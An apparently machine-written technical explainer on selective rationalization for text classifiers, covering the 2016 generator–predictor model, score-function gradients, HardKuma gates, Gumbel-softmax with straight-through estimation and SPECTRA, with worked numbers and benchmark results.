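# Rationale selection for text classifiers: differentiable binary masks, class-wise selection games, and the contrast with edit-based explanations

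## What a rationale is, and the 2016 model that learned to select one

Rationale extraction, or selective rationalization, is a method of building text classifiers that show which part of a text they used. A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of writing, such as whether a film review is positive or how many stars the reviewer gave. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass every word through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, so the output comes with no usable explanation of what in the text produced it. A rationale-extracting classifier uses two networks. The first picks a small part of the text, and the second computes the label from that part alone. The picked words are the rationale, which the system presents to the reader as the justification for its output.

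Later work builds on the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits it with the first two-player game for text, in which two networks train together. The idea of a random mask over a text is a little older. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) cites a 2008 system by Titov and McDonald that trained such a mask jointly with a classifier to summarise opinions. Bastings and colleagues replaced the on/off choice with HardKuma, a variable smooth enough for ordinary gradient training. Other researchers added more networks to the game, and a separate family of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and edits the text until the output changes. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses the two-network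 design, but handles the discrete choice with a newer method, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which makes a hard choice in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

Post hoc methods try to work out which words mattered to a classifier that has already been trained, while rationale models build the selection of words into training. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), the two also differ in purpose. Work on rationales aims at selections that people can interpret, while post hoc work often aims at mathematical measures of how well an explanation matches the model.

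### What would justify a smell rating

Lei and colleagues print a beer review in which the reviewer praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", notes the limited carbonation, and describes the aroma as "a nice blend of caramel and happiness". The reviewer gives five stars for look and four for smell. Suppose a classifier takes in this review and outputs four stars for smell. To check that output, a reader needs to know which part of the text it came from. The aroma clause would be a good answer. The phrase about colour is just as positive, but it would be a bad answer because it concerns look, not smell. Returning the whole review would not answer the question, because it would not single out any part of the text.

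Lei and colleagues turn this into two requirements. The selected words must form short, coherent pieces of text, and they must be enough on their own to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. They openly assume, but do not test, that a person can interpret a short selection.

The text is a sequence of words $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a *mask* assigns each word a number $z_i$, which is 1 if the word is kept and 0 if it is removed. Multiplying each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) by its $z_i$ leaves the rationale. The *generator* is the network that produces the mask, and the *predictor* is the network that outputs the label from the kept words. The *selection rate* is the share of words kept, so a ten-word rationale from a 145-word review has a selection rate of about 7%.

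Papers use different names for the two networks, and "encoder" can mean either one. Lei and colleagues call the predicting network the "encoder", while *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models of this kind, uses "encoder" for the network that selects and "decoder" for the one that predicts. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses "rationale selector" and "classifier". The least ambiguous terms are "generator" and "predictor", which Yu and colleagues (2019) use in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*.

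*Sufficiency* requires that the rationale alone yield nearly the same prediction as the full text. Yu and colleagues use a strict form in which the label probabilities must be identical, $p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$, where $Y$ is the label, $R$ the rationale and $X$ the text. *Comprehensiveness* requires that the words outside the rationale hold little information about the label. Yu and colleagues write this as $H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$, where $R^c$ is the text without the rationale, $H$ is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label, and $h$ is a fixed margin. Someone who saw only the leftover words should be clearly less sure of the label than someone who saw the rationale.

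Those conditions concern ideal probabilities. To score an actual classifier, DeYoung and colleagues use two subtractions. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to its own predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

If the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review without the rationale, then sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50. A good rationale has a *low* sufficiency score and a *high* comprehensiveness score.

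The 2016 model's training objective favors short, sufficient rationales but places no constraint on the words outside the selection. If a review praises the smell twice, either phrase may be enough to predict the rating, so a rationale with only one of them can be sufficient without being comprehensive.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that did not produce the estimate, which may be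 worse than having no explanation.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct output, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works. Comparing a model's selection with the words human annotators marked has the same limit, because it measures plausibility.

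Rationale models seem faithful because the predictor receives only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues treat models with this kind of hard selection as faithful by construction, and for these models they report only agreement with human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this assumption. They write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, and recall that researchers once said the same of attention weights, a claim that later work put in doubt.

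The model guarantees only that words outside the rationale do not enter the predictor. The generator still processes the whole review, and its choice of words can carry information. In a failure called degeneration, for example, the generator signals the label through commas and full stops. The predictor is also an opaque network, so the rationale doesn't show how it uses the words it receives. A ten-word rationale therefore narrows the search for the cause of an output to those ten words and the generator's choice of them.

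### The generator and the predictor of 2016

The generator of Lei and colleagues works like a tagger, attaching a probability of selection to every word. It runs over the review once from left to right and once from right to left with a recurrent network, a network that updates a running summary at each word. At word $t$ the two summaries, $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_t$, together cover the whole review as viewed from that position. A final layer turns them into a probability:

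$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t ; \overleftarrow{h}_t] + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts. The program then draws each $z_t$ at random with that probability. The word "nice" can therefore get a high probability in a sentence about aroma and a low one in a sentence about the label on the bottle.

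In this independent version, the draws do not affect one another. If "caramel" and "happiness" each have a probability of 0.5, the generator may keep one and drop the other, because it cannot select a phrase as a unit. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a recurrent version, in which the probability for word $t$ depends on the draws for words 1 to $t-1$. A small additional recurrent layer, with 30 units compared with 200 in the main layers, tracks those earlier draws.

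The predictor is another recurrent network. It processes the selected words in order, and a final layer maps its last summary to a predicted rating between 0 and 1. Its loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the reviewer's rating. The star ratings are the only supervision, so no annotator marks which words the generator should pick. Earlier work on rationales, going back to Zaidan and colleagues in 2007, also trained on words that people had marked.

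With the loss alone, the generator could keep every word and the system would collapse into an ordinary classifier. So Lei and colleagues add a penalty on the mask:

$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The sum after $\lambda_1$ counts the selected words. The sum after $\lambda_2$ counts the mask's switches between 0 and 1, which mark the edges of the selected fragments. In a six-word sentence, the masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 both select three words, but the first selects an unbroken phrase and has two switches, while the second has five. Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. At $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, the penalty is 0.0021 for the first mask and 0.0039 for the second.

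These amounts are small, but so are the errors. The paper's best network trained on full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087. Keeping every word of a 145-word review would add a penalty of 0.0435, about five times that error, while selecting ten words adds 0.003 before any penalty for switches. The penalty therefore strongly favors short selections. The two $\lambda$ values are the only control over selection length, so getting a particular selection rate requires training with several values and checking the rate each one produces.

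### Why the obvious way to train it fails

Training a neural network means computing, for each adjustable number, whether a small increase would raise or lower the cost, and then moving every number a little in the direction that lowers it. That list of slopes is the gradient. In the 2016 model the cost of a review depends on a random mask, so the quantity to lower is the average cost over all the masks that the generator might draw, each weighted by its probability:

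$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\text{cost}(z)\right] = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z), \qquad \text{cost}(z) = \text{loss}(z) + \Omega(z).$$

Computing this sum exactly is infeasible. Each word is either selected or not, so a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible masks. The average beer review has 145 words, which gives more than $10^{43}$ masks, and the predictor would have to run separately on each one. Treating the words as independent does not make the sum tractable, because the predictor's output depends on the combination of words it receives. For example, "not bad" loses its meaning if only one of the two words is selected.

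Drawing one mask, computing its loss and passing the gradient back through the whole system trains the predictor, which treats the mask as a fixed input, but not the generator. To draw $z_t$, the program takes a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.52, and keeps the word if this number is below the word's probability. Raising the probability from 0.30 to 0.31 still leaves the word out and the loss unchanged, so the slope is zero. When the probability passes 0.52, $z_t$ changes from 0 to 1 and the loss jumps, so the slope is undefined there. The generator can't learn from either case. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a survey (Wu, 2022), describes the same obstacle for hard choices inside networks generally, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points.

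### The score-function gradient

The way out is that the *average* cost does change smoothly with the probabilities, even though the cost of any single draw does not. Write $\theta$ for one of the generator's adjustable numbers. The cost of a given mask does not depend on $\theta$; only the probability of drawing that mask does. Hence

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_z p(z)\,\text{cost}(z) = \sum_z \text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial p(z)}{\partial \theta}.$$

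This is still a sum over every mask, and it is no longer an average, because the probabilities that served as weights have turned into derivatives. The repair is to multiply and divide each term by $p(z)$. The derivative of a logarithm is $\partial \log p / \partial \theta = (\partial p / \partial \theta) / p$, so the sum becomes

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

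The expression is now an average again, so it can be estimated by sampling. The program draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, multiplies each cost by the derivative of the log-probability of its mask, and takes the mean. That derivative is called the score, so the method is called the score-function estimator. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the same formula is also called the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. The name REINFORCE comes from reinforcement learning, and most papers on rationales use it. Under mild conditions the estimator is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average.

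Correct on average leaves room for a lot of error in each case, as a single word shows. Suppose the generator keeps the word with probability $p = 0.3$, and the cost is 0.2 if the word stays and 0.8 if it goes. The average cost is $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, so its true slope in $p$ is −0.6. Raising $p$ lowers the cost, as it should, since this is a useful word. The estimator has no access to that formula. It has one draw at a time:

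- If the word stays, the score is $1/p = 3.33$ and the estimate is $0.2 \times 3.33 = +0.67$.
- If the word goes, the score is $-1/(1-p) = -1.43$ and the estimate is $0.8 \times (-1.43) = -1.14$.

The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.3 \times 0.67 + 0.7 \times (-1.14) = -0.6$, which is the true slope. But no single draw gives −0.6, and in three draws out of ten the estimate has the wrong sign, so the training update makes the model keep a useful word less often. The standard deviation of one estimate is 0.83, larger than the slope's magnitude.

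This problem is much worse in a real review. A sampled mask yields one loss for the whole selection, and that loss multiplies the score of every word. If the draw keeps "blend of caramel" and also forty words about the glass, the resulting high loss counts against "caramel" as heavily as against the rest. These errors cancel only over many draws. Wu contrasts this approach with methods that differentiate through the loss. The score-function estimator uses only the loss's value, which makes it very general but noisier than methods that use the loss function's slopes.

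A standard remedy is to subtract a constant, the baseline, from the cost before multiplying by the score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that this does not change the average estimate, because the score averages to zero (in the example, $0.3 \times 3.33 - 0.7 \times 1.43 = 0$). With the average cost of 0.62 as the baseline, the two possible estimates become −1.40 and −0.26. Both now have the right sign, and the standard deviation falls from 0.83 to 0.52. Lei and colleagues mention in their closing discussion that this kind of variance reduction could be added to make training more stable.

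### What the beer reviews measured

The main test used data that McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected from the beer-rating website BeerAdvocate. It holds 1,586,259 reviews, each with free text and separate ratings for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. Work on rationales calls look "appearance" and feel "palate". A drinker's ratings of different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen to weaken that correlation.

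The data was attractive because people had labelled every sentence in a small part of it with the aspect it discusses. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, but their labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. These two independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and agreed with a kappa of 0.93. Lei and colleagues list 994 annotated reviews and used them only for testing.

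*Precision* on this test is the share of selected words that fall inside sentences labelled with the target aspect. If the smell model selects ten words and nine are in sentences labelled as smell, its precision on that review is 90%. Lei and colleagues compared their generator with two baselines. The first was a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that weights single words and word pairs, and they selected those with the highest weights. The second was an attention network, which computes a weight for every word and uses the weights to average over the text, and they selected the words with the largest weights. They tuned all the methods to select about the same amount of text.

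| Method | Appearance (13–14% of words) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The figures are precision percentages. For smell, the recurrent generator keeps around ten words per review, and about one in twenty falls outside the right sentences, compared with more than one in ten for attention. The gap is widest for appearance, at nearly 16 points, followed by palate at 15. The recurrent version learned faster, but the two versions finished close together, so the dependence between draws made little difference to the final result. Both selected poorly in the first training epochs and improved only after a period of exploration, roughly as one would expect from the noisy gradient. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt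 the model in 2019 and got similar results of 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5%.

The joint model also predicted ratings reasonably well. When trained to rate all the aspects at once, it came close to the error of the full-text network while using a small part of each review.

A precision of 95% shows that the generator found the right part of the review from star ratings alone, which was striking for 2016, but it does not show that the generator found the reason for the rating. The annotators marked which aspect each sentence discusses, not which words justify the rating, so selecting "aroma is what i think" would score 100% without explaining the rating. Precision also ignores how much of the relevant sentence the generator missed. Yu and colleagues call the task relatively easy, because a beer review often gives each aspect one sentence of clear praise or complaint, which a generator can find by topic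 words. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, all of this is evidence about plausibility.

Lei and colleagues' second test used AskUbuntu, a technical help forum, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Rationales of about 12% of the text did slightly better than full question bodies, with a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0, but titles alone reached 60.0.

The method did poorly beyond the beer data. DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt it with newer components and ran it on seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting words or sentences. They measured the overlap between the model's words and the human ones with an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the marked words that the model recovered. When trained on labels alone, as in 2016, the model scored 0.000 on five of the seven datasets and 0.322 on movie reviews, the task most like rating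 beer. Adding the human rationales to training raised three of the five zeros to between 0.23 and 0.46, but the two datasets with the longest documents stayed at zero.

Label prediction hardly suffered when the selection failed, so the prediction score did not reveal the failure. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against source texts, the version with an overlap of zero scored 0.718 on prediction, and the version with human guidance scored 0.719. For two of the five datasets, DeYoung and colleagues attributed the collapse to the REINFORCE-style training itself.

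## Selecting words with a differentiable, nearly binary variable

The score-function estimator lets the 2016 generator learn from yes-or-no draws, but its gradient is noisy. Bastings and colleagues instead draw each mask value from a distribution they call HardKuma, short for Hard Kumaraswamy, which can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or any number in between. The values in between make it possible to train the generator with ordinary gradients. The rest of the design follows Lei and colleagues. Since a mask value can now be a fraction, it can scale a word down instead of only keeping or dropping it, so "gate" is a better name for it.

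### From a uniform draw to a gate

Kumaraswamy published the underlying distribution in a hydrology journal in 1980. It covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, set its shape. The probability that a draw comes out at or below $k$ is

$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b.$$

With $a = b = 1$ all values are equally likely, and with $a = b = 0.5$ the draws pile up near 0 and near 1. Bastings and colleagues chose this distribution for its close resemblance to the better-known Beta distribution, whose two shape parameters are easy to reason about. It also has a practical advantage, which is that one can solve the formula for $k$ in a line or two:

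$$F^{-1}(u) = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}.$$

To draw a value, the program takes a random number $u$, uniform between 0 and 1, and computes $k = F^{-1}(u)$.

Such draws come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so no word would ever drop out completely. The program therefore stretches the range a little past both ends and cuts off whatever sticks out:

$$t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t)),$$

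where $l$ is slightly below 0, $r$ is slightly above 1, and $h$ is the finished gate. Bastings and colleagues took these two steps from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), who had applied them to a different smooth variable in order to make a network's parameters sparse.

Take $a = b = 0.5$ with the range stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1. Three uniform draws then give:

| Uniform draw $u$ | Kumaraswamy value $k$ | Stretched value $t$ | Gate $h$ |
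|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The chance of each outcome follows from $F$. The gate is 0 whenever $t$ is at or below 0, which happens when $k$ is at or below $0.1/1.2 = 0.083$. So

$$P(h = 0) = F\left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right) = 1 - (1 - 0.083^{0.5})^{0.5} = 0.157.$$

Similarly, the gate is 1 whenever $k$ is at least $1.1/1.2 = 0.917$, which has probability $1 - F(0.917) = 0.206$. The gate is strictly between 0 and 1 with the remaining probability, 0.637.

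The generator computes a separate $a$ and $b$ for every word, while $l$ and $r$ stay fixed. By changing the two shape numbers it can switch a word almost certainly off or almost certainly on. On the same stretched range:

| Shape | $P(h=0)$ | In between | $P(h=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5,\ b = 8$ | 0.934 | 0.066 | under 0.001 |
| $a = 1,\ b = 1$ | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| $a = 0.5,\ b = 0.5$ | 0.157 | 0.637 | 0.206 |
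| $a = 5,\ b = 0.1$ | under 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.901 |

### Why the gradient gets through

In the 2016 model the generator's numbers decide *how likely* each mask is, so the derivative has to act on a probability. In HardKuma the randomness comes from $u$, and the distribution of $u$ is the same whatever the generator does. The generator's numbers only enter the formula that turns $u$ into a gate. The average loss is therefore an average over $u$, and the derivative can move inside it:

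$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\text{loss}(h(u; a, b))\right] = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\right].$$

Reparameterization means rewriting a random quantity as a fixed formula applied to outside noise. The program draws $u$, holds it fixed, and computes how the gate would change if $a$ were slightly different.

For the draw $u = 0.5$, raising $a$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the gate from 0.575 to 0.583, a slope of about 0.78. If the predictor's loss falls at a rate of 0.6 as this gate opens, the slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-0.6 \times 0.78 = -0.47$, so the next update will open the gate further. This gives each word its own slope, instead of one loss value shared with the rest of the mask.

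However, clipping removes the gradient on some draws. At $u = 0.1$ the stretched value is −0.057, and a small change in $a$ leaves it below zero, so the gate stays at 0 and its slope is zero. The slope is also zero when the stretched value is above 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, about 36% of draws carry no gradient from the prediction loss. For the word in the first row of the table above, which the generator has nearly switched off, the figure is 93%. The more binary a gate becomes, the less often the predictor's errors can change it, so if the generator switches off a useful word by mistake, training may take a long time to switch it back on.

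### Counting words without drawing them

Lei and colleagues penalised the number of words in the sampled mask. That count jumps by whole words, so it has no usable gradient either. Bastings and colleagues penalise the *expected* count instead. A word counts as selected when its gate is anything other than 0, and the average of a yes-or-no quantity is the probability of a yes, so each word contributes $1 - P(h_i = 0)$:

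$$\mathbb{E}[\text{words selected}] = \sum_i \left(1 - P(h_i = 0)\right) = \sum_i \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{-l}{r-l}\right)^{a_i}\right)^{b_i}.$$

This is a smooth function of every $a_i$ and $b_i$ and involves no sampling, so the penalty still has a gradient when a sampled gate is exactly 0 or 1. A word with $a = b = 0.5$ contributes 0.843.

The penalty for broken-up selections works the same way. A break falls between two neighbouring words when one gate is 0 and the other is not. If the gates are independent, the two probabilities multiply. Writing $q_i$ for $P(h_i = 0)$,

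$$\mathbb{E}[\text{breaks}] = \sum_i \left[q_i(1 - q_{i+1}) + (1 - q_i)\,q_{i+1}\right].$$

Suppose four words have $q$ values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the generator will probably select the middle two. The expected number of selected words is 2.0, and the expected number of breaks is $0.82 + 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.82$. If the order is 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, the expected number of words is still 2.0, but the expected number of breaks rises to 2.46. The penalty is therefore lower when the likely words are adjacent, and it can be computed without sampling a mask. A change in gate value from 0.2 to 0.9 does not count as a break, because both words count as selected.

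For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues made each gate depend on the earlier ones by adding a small recurrent layer that feeds the earlier gates into the next word's $a$ and $b$, as in the recurrent version of the 2016 generator. They drew the gates from left to right and computed each word's contribution given the gates already drawn. The formula for a single word stays the same, but the total becomes an estimate that varies from draw to draw.

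### Steering training to a chosen length

A fixed penalty weight leaves the user guessing how much text the model will keep. Bastings and colleagues let the user name the selection rate and have training find the weight. With $R$ for the expected share of words selected and $R^*$ for the target, the objective is

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\text{networks}}\ \text{loss} + \lambda\,(R - R^*).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to add a constraint to an optimisation. The two networks are updated to lower the total, while $\lambda$ is updated to raise it. Suppose the target is 7% and the generator's expected selection rate is 20%. Then $R - R^*$ is positive, so $\lambda$ grows with every update, and the penalty for selecting words rises until the generator selects fewer. If the rate falls below 7%, the difference turns negative and $\lambda$ shrinks. Their formula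 allows $\lambda$ to go below zero, and the objective then rewards the generator for keeping more text.

Some hand-tuning remained. On the beer data, Bastings and colleagues controlled only the selection rate this way, and they chose the weight on breaks from four fixed values between 0.0001 and 0.0004.

HardKuma and the older model both have a closed form for the expected number of selected words. For the older model's independent yes-or-no draws, it is the sum of the probabilities. Yet when Bastings and colleagues tried Lagrangian control on their rebuilt version of the 2016 model, training became unstable, and the model could end up selecting every word. The noisy gradient is a likelier cause than the way the expected count is computed. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes the same pattern in sampling models generally, where strong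 penalties overpower the weak signal from REINFORCE and the generator then keeps all of the text or none of it.

At test time HardKuma makes no random draws. For each word, the program computes whether the gate is most likely to be 0, 1, or something in between. If the most likely outcome is 0 or 1, the program uses that value. Otherwise it sets the gate to the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy variable. For $a = b = 0.5$, an in-between value is most likely, with probability 0.637, so the gate is set to 0.533.

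This rule can make the final selection rate differ from the target rate used in training. A word with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.3$ has a probability of 0.475 of being off, 0.330 of lying in between and 0.196 of being fully on. It counts as 0.525 of a selected word during training, but the test rule drops it because "off" is the most likely of the three outcomes. A word with $a = b = 0.5$ counts as 0.843 of a selected word during training and as one whole selected word at test time.

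### Beer reviews, film sentences and sentence pairs

Bastings and colleagues trained HardKuma on the same beer data and with the same kind of recurrent cell as Lei and colleagues, and compared it with their own reimplementation of the sampling model. They chose the final version of each model by its error in predicting ratings, not by its precision.

| Aspect | Words selected | Sampling model, rebuilt | HardKuma |
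|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5 | 89.8 |

The last two columns give precision in percent. For palate, where the older model was weakest, a ten-word rationale has about one stray word instead of two. The selection rates matched the values the researchers had specified. HardKuma also predicted ratings with less error than the older model when both kept little text. The difference shrank as they kept more, and the network that used the full text had the lowest error.

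The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a harder test of selection because its texts are single sentences from film reviews, with no irrelevant paragraphs to discard. The task is to sort the sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. On the validation data, HardKuma was more accurate than the sampling model at every selection rate and matched the full-text network when it selected about 40% of the words. At that rate, its test accuracy was 45.84%, which is 3.6 points above the sampling model (42.22%) but about 1.5 points below the full-text network (47.4% ± 0.8).

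The treebank also has a sentiment label for each word, which makes it possible to check what kinds of words the generator drops. When about a quarter of the text was selected, most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral, and it dropped relatively more neutral words than the sampling model did. This is reasonable for a sentiment model, though it is again evidence of plausibility.

The third experiment used SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, where the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The baseline, decomposable attention, gives a weight to every pairing of a word in one sentence with a word in the other. Bastings and colleagues put a HardKuma gate on each pairing and set a target of 10% non-zero gates. The trained model used 8.5%, or about 7 of the 84 pairings for sentences of twelve and seven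 words. Accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.5%. This sparse attention is easier to inspect than full attention, but it restricts which words the model compares, so it is not a rationale in the strict sense.

### A gate of one half

The title of the 2019 paper includes the phrase "differentiable binary variables", but later papers disagree about whether HardKuma's gates are binary. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, group HardKuma with the stochastic binary variables of Lei and colleagues. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, describe it as a switch from a binary choice to a continuous variable. The second description is closer to the mathematics. In the example with $a = b = 0.5$, nearly two gates in three are fractions. Training can push the gates towards 0 or 1, but the distribution does not require this,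 and the test rule keeps a fraction when a fraction is the most likely outcome.

Only a gate of exactly 0 removes a word from the predictor's input, because a fractional gate just shrinks the word's vector. For example, a gate of 0.5 turns (0.4, −1.2, 0.8) into (0.2, −0.6, 0.4). The numbers keep the same proportions, so the predictor can still identify the word, and a later layer with larger weights could undo most of the shrinking. In principle, the predictor can identify the word even with a gate of 0.05.

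Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero gate as selected, both in the selection rate and in the precision figures. This choice is stricter because a stray word with a tiny gate still lowers precision. It also preserves the main promise of a rationale model, that the predictor received nothing from the words shown as unselected. However, it hides the differences in gate values among selected words. In a highlighted review, a word at full strength looks the same as a word at one tenth, so a reader would assume that the predictor received both in full.

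*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) uses HardKuma to pick words and image regions, but counts a unit as part of the rationale only if its gate equals 1, rather than whenever it is non-zero. The two rules can give very different rationales from identical gates. With $a = b = 0.5$, a random draw selects a word 84% of the time under the non-zero rule and 21% of the time under the equals-one rule, so selection rates from HardKuma papers are comparable only when the papers use the same rule. In a model whose predictor receives the scaled words directly, the equals-one rule would leave words out of the rationale that the predictor had used. The system of Majumder and colleagues doesn't rely on the rationale containing every word the predictor used, because its predictor also receives a representation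 of the whole input.

### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through trick

HardKuma is one of several ways to get a gradient through a choice. The most common alternative in rationale work is Gumbel-softmax, also called the Concrete distribution. For a single keep-or-drop decision it takes the word's score $s$, adds random noise and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, who select tiles from microscope slides instead of words, write it as

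$$z = \sigma\left(\frac{s + \log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. As with HardKuma, the noise comes from outside, so the gradient can pass through to $s$.

The temperature controls how close the gate comes to 0 or 1. For a word with a 30% chance of selection ($s = -0.85$) and a draw of $\epsilon = 0.8$, the gate is 0.53 at a temperature of 5, 0.63 at 1, and 0.995 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the choices sharper but the gradients more erratic, so practitioners usually start high and lower it during training. *Learn from A Rationalist* lowers it from 5 to 0.1 on an exponential schedule, reaching about 0.7 at the halfway point. Unlike a HardKuma gate, this one never reaches exactly 0 or 1 at any temperature.

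The straight-through estimator closes that gap by rounding the gate to 0 or 1 in the forward pass, so the predictor receives a binary mask and no information from dropped words. The backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth gate, so the generator still receives a gradient.

The straight-through estimator gives a biased estimate of the slope of the true average loss. In the one-word example from the 2016 model, the generator keeps a useful word with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.8 without it, and the true slope is −0.6. Suppose that at fractional gates the predictor's loss follows the curve $0.8 - 1.2z + 0.6z^2$, which matches both values. Its slope is −1.2 at $z = 0$ and 0 at $z = 1$. The simplest straight-through estimator uses the slope at the sampled value of $z$, so its average is $0.7 \times (-1.2) + 0.3 \times 0 = -0.84$. Taking more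 draws does not remove this error. But in this example the estimate never has the wrong sign, and its standard deviation is 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the score-function estimator.

Bastings and colleagues rejected straight-through estimators, which keep each choice binary, because of this bias and used only unbiased estimators. Their HardKuma gates can take fractional values, and their gradient is unbiased for the average loss of that softened model. It is not unbiased for the 2016 model, whose gates are strictly binary.

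*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) produces a hard mask differently, by keeping a fixed percentage of words with the highest scores. To get a gradient, it shifts the scores by a multiple of the loss's gradient, selects the top words again with the same random noise, and compares the two masks. The words that entered or left the mask show which scores should change. An adaptive version sets the size of the shift automatically.

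### SPECTRA, which draws nothing at random

Guerreiro and Martins dropped sampling altogether. In their model, SPECTRA, the generator gives every word a score, and a layer of the network then solves a small optimisation problem to turn the scores into gates. It looks for the gates $z_i$ between 0 and 1 that maximise

$$\sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i\, z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i z_i \le B.$$

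The scores $s_i$ reward selecting useful words, the bonuses $r_i$ reward keeping neighbouring words together, and the budget $B$ caps the rationale's length. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores while still setting many gates to exactly 0. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) introduced this layer for structures such as grammatical trees and showed how to pass gradients back through the solution.

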